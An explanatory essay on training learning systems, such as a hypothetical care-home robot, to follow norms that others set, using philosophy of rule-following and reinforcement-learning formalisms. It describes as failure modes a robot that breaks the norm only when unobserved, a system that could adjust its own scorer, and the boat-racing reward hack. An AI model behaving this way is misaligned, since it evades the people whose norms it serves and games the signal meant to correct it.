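# Training learning systems to follow norms that others set

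## What norms are and how learning systems are trained

A norm is a standard that a group upholds about what conduct is permitted. Some norms forbid theft or breaking promises, while others govern how close to stand to a stranger or how loudly to talk. Groups differ in their norms and revise them, often without announcing it. A learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error instead of following step-by-step instructions. Training one to follow norms is harder than training it to win at chess because other people decide what counts as success, and they may disagree, keep silent or change their minds.

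*NormGym* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which presents a simulated world where AI agents meet unfamiliar norms, gives the example of a robot starting work in a care home. No document tells it how residents line up for snacks, when someone may change the television channel, or which routes across the common room disturb people. Suppose also that the armchairs by the window go to whoever has lived in the home longest. A new human employee would learn this fairly quickly from watching, corrections and occasional disapproving looks. The robot is also a newcomer, meaning a learner that enters a group whose norms are already in force and unknown to it.

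### Norms, habits, orders and tastes

Much of what the robot's cameras record has nothing to do with norms. In the afternoon residents drift to the sunny side of the room, and at four o'clock they queue for tea. Both are regularities, and their frequency does not show which is a norm. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, identify norms by what maintains the pattern. People drink a lot of water on a hot day because of the heat and their biology, but they queue at a bus stop partly because others punish queue-jumpers and reward queueing with, for example, inclusion and status. The definition is deliberately loose, and even covers marching among Mormon crickets, which eat members of the swarm that stop.

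*Diagnosing Norms* (2017), by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, distinguishes customs from social norms by people's reasons for following them. Using an umbrella is a custom, since people do it whatever their neighbours do. Following a social norm is conditional on other people, because a person does so out of an expectation that others will and a belief that others think one should. So the robot's designers can check for a norm by watching what happens to a resident who walks to the front of the queue, or by finding out whether residents would stop queuing if they thought nobody else cared.

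Counting behaviour can also miss a norm that exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts a 1972 study of the Ik, a people then close to starvation, whose hunters went out alone so that nobody could claim a share of the catch. An observer would have seen hardly any sharing, but only a norm of sharing explains why the hunters hid.

Now suppose the manager orders the robot to stay out of the kitchen and threatens to switch it off if it enters. The legal philosopher John Austin thought law was a command of this kind, given by a sovereign and backed by a threat. H. L. A. Hart replied, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains, that a gunman who demands money does the same thing, and his victim is obliged to pay but has no obligation to. For Hart, a rule exists only if people treat it as a common standard that justifies criticism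 of others and of themselves. The encyclopedia also raises the objection that Hart required only officials to take this attitude to the basic rules of a legal system, so an ordinary citizen who merely obeys seems no better placed than the gunman's victim. A robot that queues only because of a penalty is in much the same position, even if every resident accepts the queue as fair.

A resident who asks the robot to stop humming today is expressing a preference, which doesn't bind anyone tomorrow. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, describe norms as lasting standards that apply to anyone in equivalent circumstances, including the person who voices them. Whether a norm applies depends on the circumstances, so a punch is acceptable in a boxing match but usually not outside one. Schmidt and Rakoczy also stress that a norm must be possible to break, so a locked door that keeps the robot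 out of a bedroom is not a norm. Li and colleagues build this into their simulation, where a forbidden move is physically possible but brings a public penalty afterwards.

That penalty is a sanction, a response by another agent that expresses approval or disapproval of conduct. Punishment is a negative sanction. A group's classification is its sorting of actions into permitted and punishable, apart from how anyone enforces it. Classifications are dense, in that they cover permitted actions as well as punishable ones. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that leaving people free to choose their own books is as much a norm as forbidding blasphemous ones. Sanctions can convey little information, because people often fall silent, look away or stop cooperating without saying which rule someone broke.

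A newcomer has to work out from such limited evidence which rules exist, whom they cover, when they apply, and what happens when someone breaks them. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) adds that people who adopt a norm often become motivated to enforce it as well as comply with it. For example, a human staff member who has learned the seating rule may ask a visitor to move.

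### Why a norm needs other people to enforce it

*NormGym* and *Reading the Room* both draw on a model of how a group of people comes to enforce the same standard. The model comes from *What is Law?* (2011), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who co-authored both papers, and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In it, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, and there are no police or courts to make the seller compensate them. The seller can avoid the cost *c* of a proper delivery and still keep the price *P*. A buyer can respond only by not buying next time.

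Some numbers help. Let the price be 100 and the cost 55, and let money in the next period count for 90 per cent of money now. Cheating one buyer gains the seller 55. If only that buyer stays away, the seller loses a later profit of 45, worth 40.5 today, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away the loss is 81, and cheating no longer pays. In general, with a discount factor δ (here 0.9), a lone boycott fails and a joint one succeeds whenever

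δ*P* / (1 + δ) < *c* < 2δ*P* / (1 + 2δ).

A joint boycott requires both buyers to count the same delivery as wrongful. Each has a private way of judging, which the other cannot reconstruct with reasonable effort. They lack a shared classification, which a guild, a court or the village elders can supply without having any power to punish.

It remains to explain why an unharmed buyer would give up a worthwhile purchase over someone else's grievance. In the model, staying away signals that the arrangement still holds. If this buyer shops as usual, everyone concludes that joint punishment is over, and the buyer loses its protection too. Giving up the purchase is worthwhile only if the classification is general enough to protect each member, is stable enough that punishment today helps predict punishment tomorrow, and gives members a way to get their own complaints included.

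This proves that self-interested agents can sustain such an order under the model's assumptions. The proof doesn't cover how groups settle on a classification in the first place. Hadfield and Weingast were also writing about law, where an identifiable body deliberately chooses the classification. Nobody chose the one in the care home, and it exists only in what residents do and what they object to, so the robot can learn it only from those.

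The unharmed buyer's boycott is an instance of third-party punishment, in which a bystander whom a violation did not harm gives something up to penalise the violator. Experimenters study it with a game in which one player receives money and decides how much to share with a second. A third player watches and can spend their own money to take money from the first. In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, the economists Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) found that almost two-thirds of these bystanders punished unfair splits, and punished more heavily the more unfair the split was. People directly harmed by the violation punished much more heavily than bystanders did. Andrews and colleagues report considerable disagreement over whether people routinely punish as third parties outside such games, particularly in societies unlike the Western, industrialised ones that supply most experimental subjects.

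A sanction also conveys a message, which can matter as much as the penalty. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, paid some punishers a bonus for each punishment. Unpaid punishers punished 51 per cent of players who kept everything and 8 per cent of those who split equally, while paid punishers punished 72 and 23 per cent. Players shared less when punishers were paid, even in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

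In a further experiment, the researchers rigged the feedback so that selfish players always lost money and sharers never did, whether or not their supposed punisher received a bonus. The material consequences were therefore identical in the two groups. Sharing rose in both over eight rounds, but the gap between them never closed. Alam and Rai conclude that payment makes it less clear what punishment conveys about the punisher's motives and the norm in force. Part of the effect came from fear of unfair treatment. In another experiment, sharing under paid punishers recovered strongly once the rules made it impossible to punish an equal split. Turning residents' disapproval into a number likewise keeps the penalty but may lose what the disapproval conveys about the norm.

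### Learning from labels and from rewards

Machine learning works with numbers, and supervised learning is the simplest way to get them. Engineers collect examples labeled with the right answer, say ten thousand video clips of the common room that staff have marked "permitted" or "not permitted". A neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, takes in a clip and outputs a probability for each label. A loss function measures how far the output is from the staff's answer. The training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this until the network also does well on clips it has not seen.

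The same method can produce behaviour. If the "right answer" is whatever a member of staff did next, the network learns to imitate staff. But it imitates everything they do, so it learns to drift towards the sun in the afternoon as well as to queue.

Reinforcement learning replaces the right answers with a score. At each moment the system is in some state, here the positions of the robot, the residents and the tea trolley. It takes an action, such as a step forward or a pause. The rule by which it chooses, usually a neural network, is its policy. After each action it receives a reward, a single number, and the world moves to a new state. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

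*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return to expect from action *a* in state *s*. After each step it moves that estimate a little towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Other methods adjust the policy directly and make an action more likely when the return beats expectations. Either way the system has to try things out, and in a care home that can mean jumping the queue to find out what happens.

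Suppose fetching a cup of tea earns a reward of 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Going straight to the front takes two steps, for a return of about 9.0, while waiting in line takes six, for about 7.4, so a robot with this reward jumps the queue. Li and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever the newcomer incurs a sanction. If λ is 3 and the sanction always comes one step in, the return from jumping the queue falls to about 6.2, and waiting is better. If residents object only half the time, jumping returns about 7.6 on average and is again the better choice. The calculation includes the size of the penalty and the chance of incurring it, but does not represent the queue as a standard.

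So far the residents have been part of the environment. In a Markov game, the version of reinforcement learning for several agents, each of them has their own policy and reward. All the agents act at once, and the next state depends on the current state and all their actions. A glare or a reprimand is then one of the actions an agent can take, with its own drawbacks and consequences, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model. Learning becomes less stable because the robot's best policy depends on what the residents do, and if they are learning too, that policy changes during training.

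*NormGym* simplifies this. Scripts control the other agents, and a red X automatically appears over anyone who breaks the norm, so no agent has to decide whether punishing is worth the effort. The newcomer sees the full state, everyone's actions and every red X, but is not shown the norm, which stays the same throughout an episode. The norms are also what researchers call silly rules, arbitrary norms whose content doesn't directly affect anyone's welfare.

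In a real care home there is no automatic red X, and residents will not score every step a robot takes during training. Engineers get round this with a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to predict how the judges would score a behaviour. Typically a judge sees two clips, A and B, and says which is better. The network assigns them scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and training adjusts the scores so that

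1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

matches the probability that the judge picks A. A lead of two points corresponds to about 88 per cent. The reward model can then score millions of trial runs that no person will ever watch. Developers of language models use the same technique, with written answers in place of clips, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Wynn and colleagues argue that this method cannot by itself teach a system to follow a group's norms, because it fits the system to individuals, or to an aggregate of them, rather than to the interactions between them. The strength of this objection depends partly on the question the judges answer. Asking "Would people here object to this?" instead of "Which clip do you prefer?" at least collects their views on what the group classifies as unacceptable, rather than their own tastes. But averaging the answers to either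 question loses the information about who would support whose complaint, and on Hadfield and Weingast's account, that support makes punishment effective.

Two questions remain. The first is whether other people's verdicts can serve as a training target at all, since people sometimes don't voice them, sometimes express only a personal view, and sometimes are paid to give them. The second is how to tell whether the training has succeeded. Any finite record of approvals fits more than one rule, and a robot that waits quietly in line may have learned only how likely it is to be scolded if it doesn't.

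## What it takes for a learner to count as held to a norm

Suppose the care-home robot, after a month of queuing for tea, pushes in while everyone is watching television and nobody is likely to scold it. It has broken the rule "wait your turn" but not the rule "wait your turn whenever somebody is likely to scold you". To decide whether the robot made a mistake, we need to know what makes one of these rules, rather than the other, the standard for its conduct. Philosophers have argued about the same question for people for some seventy years, mostly using examples from arithmetic because nobody disagrees about how to add.

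### Seeming right and being right

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to continue number series. The pupil learns to follow the order "+2" and passes tests up to 1000. Asked to continue past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil claims to have gone on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because the pupil agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand an order to start with steps of 2 and make the steps larger by 2 after each thousand.

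The teacher never thought about 1002 when giving the order, let alone about 100036, so no such thought can support what the teacher will want to claim, that the order meant 1002 all along. The teacher may have meant the pupil to write the next number but one every time, but that is another sentence, and teacher and pupil disagree about what follows from it at each step.

Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, made the puzzle harder to shake off. Take someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and define a function called quus:

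*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose a person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that they should have answered 5, because by "plus" they always meant "quus", a function that gives 5 here but matches addition on every sum they had done before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic doesn't dispute the arithmetic and grants the person a perfect memory. The challenge is to name the fact about the person that made it true that they meant addition. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, notes that the problem applies to all linguistic expressions, so it covers "queue" and "your turn" as much as "plus".

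Kripke's sceptic rejects about ten candidates for the fact that makes someone mean addition. The one that matters most for machines is a disposition, on the proposal that someone means addition if they would give the sum whenever asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three objections. A person's dispositions are finite, and don't cover numbers too long to take in during a lifetime. A person can also be disposed to make systematic mistakes, such as answering 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6, and the proposal would treat these as correct answers for some other function. Finally, meaning addition settles what someone ought to answer, and a disposition is only a fact about what they will answer.

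The first objection applies only partly to a neural network. Its parameters fix an output for every input it can receive, so engineers can compute what the robot would do in a queue of any length without having to observe one. The other two objections still apply. The parameters produce the robot's mistakes in the same way as the rest of its behaviour, and nothing in them identifies which actions are mistakes. Even the claim that the parameters settle its behaviour needs qualification because, as Wittgenstein points out, people who think of a machine's movements as already determined forget that its parts can bend, break off or melt. To call that a breakdown, someone has to compare the actual machine with the one its makers intended.

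A standard must allow for a difference between seeming right and being right. Wittgenstein gives the example of a diarist who writes "S" whenever a certain private sensation returns, and who can check an entry only against the impression that the sensation is the same. For the diarist, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and Wittgenstein concludes that we cannot talk about "right" here at all. A robot that scored its own conduct and could also adjust the scorer would be in the same position, because it could reach a perfect score by adjusting the scorer to fit whatever it did.

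### The same gap in a training set

The loss function that guides supervised learning has the form

*L*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *f* is the network, the *x*ᵢ are the *n* training examples, the *y*ᵢ are the labels and ℓ measures the error on one example. The network enters this formula only through its outputs on those *n* examples. Any two networks that agree on all of them therefore have the same loss, whatever they do elsewhere. Suppose the longest queue in ten thousand clips of the common room has eight people in it. "Join the back of the line" fits the labels perfectly. So does "join the back if there are eight people or fewer, and otherwise go to the front". Testing on further clips from the same month won't separate the two rules unless one of those clips shows a longer queue.

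Engineers encountered this problem independently of Kripke. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes training procedures that can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave very differently in deployment. Its examples include medical imaging, language processing and predicting clinical risk from health records.

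Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, connect the two literatures with experiments on addition. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to add numbers of up to 15 digits. It got 94.44 per cent of these sums right, but only 0.10 per cent at 16 or 17 digits and none at 18 or 19. They then added a scheme that indicates each digit's column to another small model, trained on up to 20 digits. Its accuracy rose from zero to 72.85 per cent at 21 and 22 digits, and from zero to 34.20 per cent at 23 and 24. The scheme only makes some ways of extending the examples easier to learn than others, and contains no procedure for carrying.

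These results show that, in practice, a learner's answer to a new case comes from the examples together with its built-in leanings, or inductive biases. Those leanings explain which rule the learner will pick up, and a sensible designer chooses them with care, but they don't make that rule correct. A robot with a strong leaning towards the eight-person rule would still be wrong to walk to the front of a queue of nine. The results don't establish Kripke's conclusion. Even if a model correctly added numbers of every length people tried, the sceptic could ask the same question about the lengths nobody had tried. The results also aren't evidence about the arithmetic of much larger systems.

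### Why neither written rules nor regular behaviour will do

The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), uses these puzzles to rule out two simple accounts of what a norm is.

On the first account, norms are explicit rules, and acting correctly means acting as the rule says. But people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so if correctness always came from a rule, applying the first rule would require a second, and the second a third. Suppose the care home puts up a sign reading "No pushing in", and a resident leaves the line to fetch her glasses, then returns to her old place. The sign doesn't specify whether that counts as pushing in. The manager adds that people who leave briefly keep their place, but then someone has to decide how long "briefly" is. Each addition may settle a practical dispute, but people still have to apply it correctly. At some point they must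 know how to apply a rule without consulting another, so for Brandom explicit rules rest on norms implicit in what people do.

Wittgenstein had made the same argument with the example of a signpost. A person can follow a signpost only if there is an established custom of using signposts, and there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it. Giving a machine the text of a rule therefore doesn't settle how to apply it. Barman and colleagues tried giving Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a step-by-step procedure for checking whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive: assume they are, read from left to right, and change the answer on meeting a counterexample. The procedure helped on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. The model failed to execute the procedure, whereas Brandom's regress is a point of logic and would apply equally to a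 model that made no mistakes.

The second account drops rules and equates the norm with a regularity in behaviour. Brandom generalizes Kripke's argument against this account and calls it the gerrymandering argument. Any finite stretch of conduct fits many regularities, and whatever someone does next continues at least one of them, as the pupil does by writing 1004. If being correct only means fitting some regularity in what one has done, nobody ever makes a mistake. A theorist can avoid this by choosing which regularity is relevant, but the difference between right and wrong then comes from that choice and not from the conduct.

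### Can sanctions make a norm?

If the norm isn't in a text or in the learner's own regularities, it may lie in how other people treat what the learner does, a proposal Brandom develops. People treat each other's actions as correct or incorrect in practice before they have any words for it, for example by rewarding some actions and punishing others. The proposal appeals to engineers because a machine can receive rewards and penalties.

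Brandom imagines a community in which nobody may enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from a particular tree. In one version, members beat anyone who enters without a leaf. An observer could describe that punishment without normative words, as sticks hitting a back. In another version, the offender may no longer attend a festival. This punishment changes what the offender is entitled to do and need not affect their body. An observer can understand it only by understanding that attending the festival would now also be wrong for the offender.

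The care home has both sorts of penalty. The robot may get a shove or a reward penalty of 3, or the residents may decide that it has lost its turn to choose the television channel. The lost turn is a penalty only in a group that already treats some people as entitled to choose the channel and others as not.

Brandom rejects the behavioural theory that a violation is whatever the group is disposed to punish, which would let an engineer measure the norm directly. His argument about regularities applies here too, because punishing is also conduct, and any finite record of it fits many patterns. If residents have objected to every case of queue-jumping so far, and no queue has been longer than eight, their record fits both a norm against all queue-jumping and a norm that covers only queues of up to eight. The theory therefore faces the same problem with the residents' conduct as with the robot's.

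It also leaves no room for mistakes by the people who punish. Residents sometimes scold the wrong person or miss an offence. Calling an action wrong means that punishment would be appropriate, which is different from predicting that it will come. In *NormGym*, a red X automatically marks every wrong action and no others, so a newcomer trained there has no opportunity to learn the difference between doing wrong and being marked.

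So Brandom concludes that sanctions must themselves be things people can do correctly or incorrectly, with "norms all the way down". But if sanctions need norms, it is hard to see how they could have brought norms into existence, and if they don't, the gerrymandering argument applies to them. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, names circularity and reductionism as the two predominant charges against the book. Lauer defends a reading that escapes both, but it involves correcting Brandom's description of his own project. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* is more critical and counts the chapter with these arguments among the book's most unsatisfactory parts. Another defence accepts the circle as a feature of the practice itself, in which people's reactions influence one another and calling a punishment unfair is one way they bring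 those reactions into agreement.

The circle is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain how norms arose in a world without them. An engineer has an easier job, because the robot joins residents who already have norms and already correct each other's corrections. The engineer's difficulty is that the training code receives only a number. The shove and the lost turn may both be entered as −3, which doesn't show whether the residents were right to impose the penalty.

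### When everyone is wrong

One objection to appealing to the community is that a whole community can be wrong. Everybody in the care home believes that Mrs Hall has lived there longest and is therefore entitled to a window armchair, and they scold Mr Osei when he sits in it. But the admissions book shows that he arrived a month before her, so all the residents have misapplied their own norm. This mistake is separate from any they might make about whether the norm itself is unfair or harmful.

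Kripke's answer to the sceptic relies on the community. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his account, people may say that someone means addition by "plus" once they have seen the person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Kripke denied that this makes the right answer whatever nearly everyone would give, which would be the theory of dispositions applied to a group. Wittgenstein considers whether human agreement decides what is true, and replies that people agree in the language they use, which is an agreement in "form of life" and not in opinions.

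It is doubtful that this meets the objection. The philosopher Crispin Wright held that communal practice can support a thinner notion of correctness, but that a community has no better claim than a lone speaker to meanings that settle every future case in advance. He reaffirmed both claims in an article on Kripke's book (Wright 1984). The group as a whole has nothing to be out of step with in the way that an individual can be out of step with the group.

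Brandom thinks theories of this kind wrongly treat "the community" as a person who delivers verdicts, when only particular people assess anything, and they disagree. In his account, each participant tracks what others have committed themselves to and judges whether they are entitled to those commitments. Everyone therefore distinguishes what is correct from what someone takes to be correct, and no one's view has final authority, not even the majority's. This explains why a single resident with the admissions book can intelligibly tell all the others that they are mistaken. It is less clear that the account supplies a standard they could all fail to meet, rather than just a shared conviction that one exists.

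For the armchairs, the residents' own procedures are enough to correct mistakes. They care about who arrived first, they accept the book as evidence, and most would withdraw the scolding once they saw it. The verdict that counts is the one that survives such correction. With arbitrary norms, there may be nothing further to be wrong about. If the residents all accept that people queue on the left of the trolley, and would still accept it after any amount of thought, it is hard to say what would make the right-hand side correct.

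This affects what engineers should store. Barman and colleagues observe that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgements about a fixed set of cases. The scolding of Mr Osei would remain in such a record as a correct label until someone reconsidered it.

### Can a learner's history supply the standard?

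Other philosophers explain norms without appealing to a community. A heart that stops pumping has failed, though nobody disapproves of it, because pumping is what hearts are for. Ruth Millikan argues that biological functions of this kind can answer Kripke's sceptic. Her example, in a 1990 article, is the male hoverfly, which turns to intercept passing females. No fly has ever thought about the rule that relates its turn to the movement of the image on its eye. But its ancestors caught females by turning in accordance with that rule, which explains why flies have this mechanism today. On this account, a fly that turns the wrong way makes an error even if no other flies exist.

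One can invent a quus-like rival rule that fits every turn the ancestors made but requires something bizarre at an angle none of them met. Millikan replies that matching the rival rule does not explain why the ancestors succeeded. We can therefore use an explanation of their success to choose between rules that fit the list of turns equally well, and Brandom's argument against regularities doesn't apply directly to such an explanation.

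Fred Dretske extended the idea to learning within a single life. If an internal state comes to control an animal's movements because it reliably indicated some condition during training, it then has the function of indicating that condition, and it can perform that function badly. This seems similar to machine learning, where training keeps the parameter settings that led to good results.

However, a history can support more than one job. Dretske discussed bacteria that carry tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets point the bacteria downwards, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to them. A bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere swims up and dies. Its magnet worked correctly if its job is to follow the magnetic field, but failed if its job is to find water without oxygen. In the bacterium's home waters, following the field also led to water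 without oxygen, so its evolutionary history doesn't obviously favour either description.

The robot's history is ambiguous in the same way, but the consequence is worse. Training kept its parameters because they made it wait in line, which also kept it from incurring penalties, and only the penalties entered the reward. On a strict account of function, the robot's function may well be to avoid penalties, in which case pushing in unseen is not an error. The account makes error possible, but it may supply the wrong standard. A defender of Millikan can reply that artefacts also take functions from their makers' purposes, and that the makers wanted a robot that respects the queue. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the standard depend on other people again, since respecting the queue means doing whatever the residents' norm requires.

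Changes to a norm cause another difficulty. If the residents agree in March to give the armchairs to whoever has the worst hips, the norm changes without altering the robot's training history. A function-based account can handle this if training selected the robot for following whatever rule is in force. But if training selected it for giving way to the longest-standing resident, the robot would violate the new norm while still performing its function.

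### Criteria an engineer could apply

These disputes leave five criteria that an engineer can check. They apply to the whole arrangement of learner, training signal and group, and philosophers don't accept all of them.

1. Error is possible. There must be some conduct that the training would produce and that would still be wrong. If the only definition of a violation is "whatever lowers the reward", the arrangement fails. Almost everyone in this debate accepts the criterion, and they disagree over what makes the error an error.

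2. The standard lies outside the learner. Nothing the robot does to its own scorer or memory should change what counts as pushing in. Millikan and Dretske can accept this much, since a history is outside the learner's present control, but they deny that the standard must lie in other people. Readers of Wittgenstein also disagree about whether someone alone on an island could follow a rule. He says that it can't be something only one person does only once, but he also says that a human being can give himself orders, obey them, and blame and punish himself. For norms in the sense of standards that a group upholds, the matter is settled by definition.

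3. The standard covers new cases. Wittgenstein distinguishes teaching that applies only to the examples given from teaching that "points beyond" them. A test should therefore include a queue of nine, or a resident who leaves to fetch her glasses, and the residents should judge these cases without seeing what the robot did. Kripke's sceptic disputes that anything determines the right answer in advance. A milder doubt is more practical: if the residents split evenly, there may be no answer yet for the robot to get wrong.

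4. Correction changes conduct, and changes it beyond the case corrected. The pupil who writes 1004 fails here, because repeating the examples has no effect. As a condition for being subject to a norm this is too strong. A stubborn thief is still bound by the rule against theft. It is better understood as a condition for taking part in the practice, and a robot that nobody can correct is one that the residents can only restrain.

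5. The standard binds when nobody is watching. If violations are simply what people punish, an unseen violation is a contradiction in terms. If violations are what people would be right to punish, the robot that pushes in during the television programme has done wrong, even though records of sanctions contain nothing about conduct that nobody noticed. The behavioural theory of sanctions therefore conflicts with this criterion, and Brandom's version supports it. Whether the robot in fact complies when unobserved is a separate, empirical question.

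The list doesn't require the learner to act because of the rule, which some philosophers would call the most important condition. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) notes that stating a rule that fits a system is different from knowing that the rule structures what the system does, and that there is no agreed objective way to tell these apart. Correct results are weak evidence that a system followed a rule. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B an explicit procedure for addition and asked it to write out every step. On five-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 sums right but wrote a correct sequence of steps for only 24 of those 90.

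Looking inside the learner seems the natural remedy, and Wittgenstein considered it for people being taught to read aloud. To the objection that better knowledge of the brain would let us see when the reading connection was set up, he replied by asking what the objector actually knew about such things. Researchers can now look inside a network. Barman and colleagues examined a version of Llama-3.2-1B with extra training on the structure of numbers, and could read the last digit of the sum from its internal state 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent after ordinary training. The version with extra training still failed on longer numbers.

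## How a signal set by others differs from a fixed reward function

The most direct way to make the care-home robot respect the tea queue is to write the rule into its reward, adding points for a cup of tea and subtracting points for pushing in. This is a fixed reward function, a scoring rule that the designer sets before training and that other people's later judgments don't change. It works only for the situations the designer thought of.

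### The gaps in any objective written in advance

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. An ideal contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would state what a worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists have recognised for decades that people can rarely write one. Nobody foresees every situation, drafting a clause for each one costs too much, and a court may not be able to verify the facts a clause depends on. Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. Two parties who agree on 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 don't mean to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

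Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score by circling targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such failures as routine and largely unavoidable.

The main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After training, a vase appears in its path. The reward counts only boxes, so the robot ignores the vase and knocks it over. A human worker who is paid per box and told nothing about vases walks around it, because the worker's contract has implied terms. The worker can infer from the surrounding norms and laws that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

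A clause about vases, or a general instruction to disturb as little as possible, doesn't solve the problem, because what the robot should do depends on what the people there would condemn. The boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients need urgently, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the robot to be able to predict condemnation, whatever its content, instead of relying on a stored list of norms. It would then give a negative weight to any action it expects the community to judge wrongful.

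Specifying more of the reward can make behaviour worse. Economists have shown that an employer sometimes does better by weakening the incentive for work that is easy to measure, because a strong incentive draws effort away from other work. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Similarly, a large reward for serving tea quickly could make a robot less considerate if nobody can measure consideration.

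The analogy is weak in one respect, as the paper partly concedes, because reputation and shame seem hard to transfer to a machine. A human worker already has a reputation to lose and can feel shame, so the community's penalties matter to the worker without any effort by the employer. The proposed substitute is an internal loss that applies whenever the system predicts condemnation, but a designer still has to decide how large that loss is.

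### The norm as a hidden variable

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, formalizes this idea. It notes that norms and laws also have gaps, and proposes public bodies that would issue classifications for AI agents to consult. The formulas below follow the essay's verbal definitions.

The setting is again a Markov game. A classification *C* labels each action in each state, and here *C*(*s*, *a*) = 1 means that the action is impermissible. A sanctioning scheme σ gives the probabilities of each agent's responses to a violation they observe. For example, Mrs Hall might scold a queue-jumper with probability 0.6 and otherwise do nothing. A joint policy π\* specifies how everyone behaves, including those who enforce the norm. It is a sanctioning equilibrium if agents respond to violations with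 sanctions and nobody could do better by changing only their own policy. Mrs Hall must therefore be unable to do better by ceasing to scold, just as the unharmed buyer in Hadfield and Weingast's model could not do better by ceasing to boycott.

Because the model keeps *C* separate from σ, it can represent a sanction without a violation, as when residents scold Mr Osei for sitting in a chair that is his by their own rule, and a violation that goes unsanctioned, as when the robot pushes in unseen. A record of penalties alone can't represent either case. But the model takes *C* as given, so it doesn't explain what makes that classification, rather than a quus-like rival, the one the residents hold.

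A newcomer doesn't know θ = (*C*, σ, π\*). The essay treats its situation as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the learner is unsure which world it is in and keeps a probability *b*(θ) for each candidate. When it takes action *a* in state *s* and then observes *o*, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

*b*′(θ) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*, θ) · *b*(θ).

The robot's reward in each candidate world is the material payoff minus the sanctions it expects there. Suppose it thinks that residents are equally likely to queue on the left or the right of the tea trolley, and that they object to half of all mistakes. If it tries the left and nobody objects, the probability that the left is the permitted side rises from a half to two-thirds. A single objection would instead show that the right is the permitted side, so a sanction provides evidence as well as lowering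 the robot's reward.

Normative competence, the ability to work out which norms a community enforces and to act well given them, now has a measure. A policy π is competent to within ε, over a distribution μ of possible communities, if

E over θ ~ μ of [*V*\*(θ) − *V*^π(θ)] ≤ ε,

where *V*^π(θ) is the return the newcomer gets and *V*\*(θ) is the return of an agent that knew θ from the start. Because the average runs over many communities, perfect conduct in one home is only weak evidence of competence.

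Normative compliance means keeping to the community's norms even where a violation would go unpunished. The essay measures it by sanction regret, the number of sanctionable actions a policy takes in excess of the equilibrium policy, with later ones counting for less:

SR(π) = E under π of [Σ γᵗ *C*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] − E under π\* of [Σ γᵗ *C*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)].

The formula counts actions that *C* forbids, whether or not anyone reacts. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell connect this with Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer of one's own conduct. For Smith, a moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, even if nobody will ever blame them.

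### One robot design moves house, and so does another

Suppose residents of home A queue on the left of the tea trolley and object to anyone on the right, while home B has the opposite rule. In each of ten rounds, a robot fetches one cup of tea, worth 2 points, with no discounting. One robot has a built-in penalty of 3 points for standing on the right, and the other loses 3 points whenever residents object. After training in home A, both robots queue on the left and each earn 20 points, so an observer there couldn't tell them apart.

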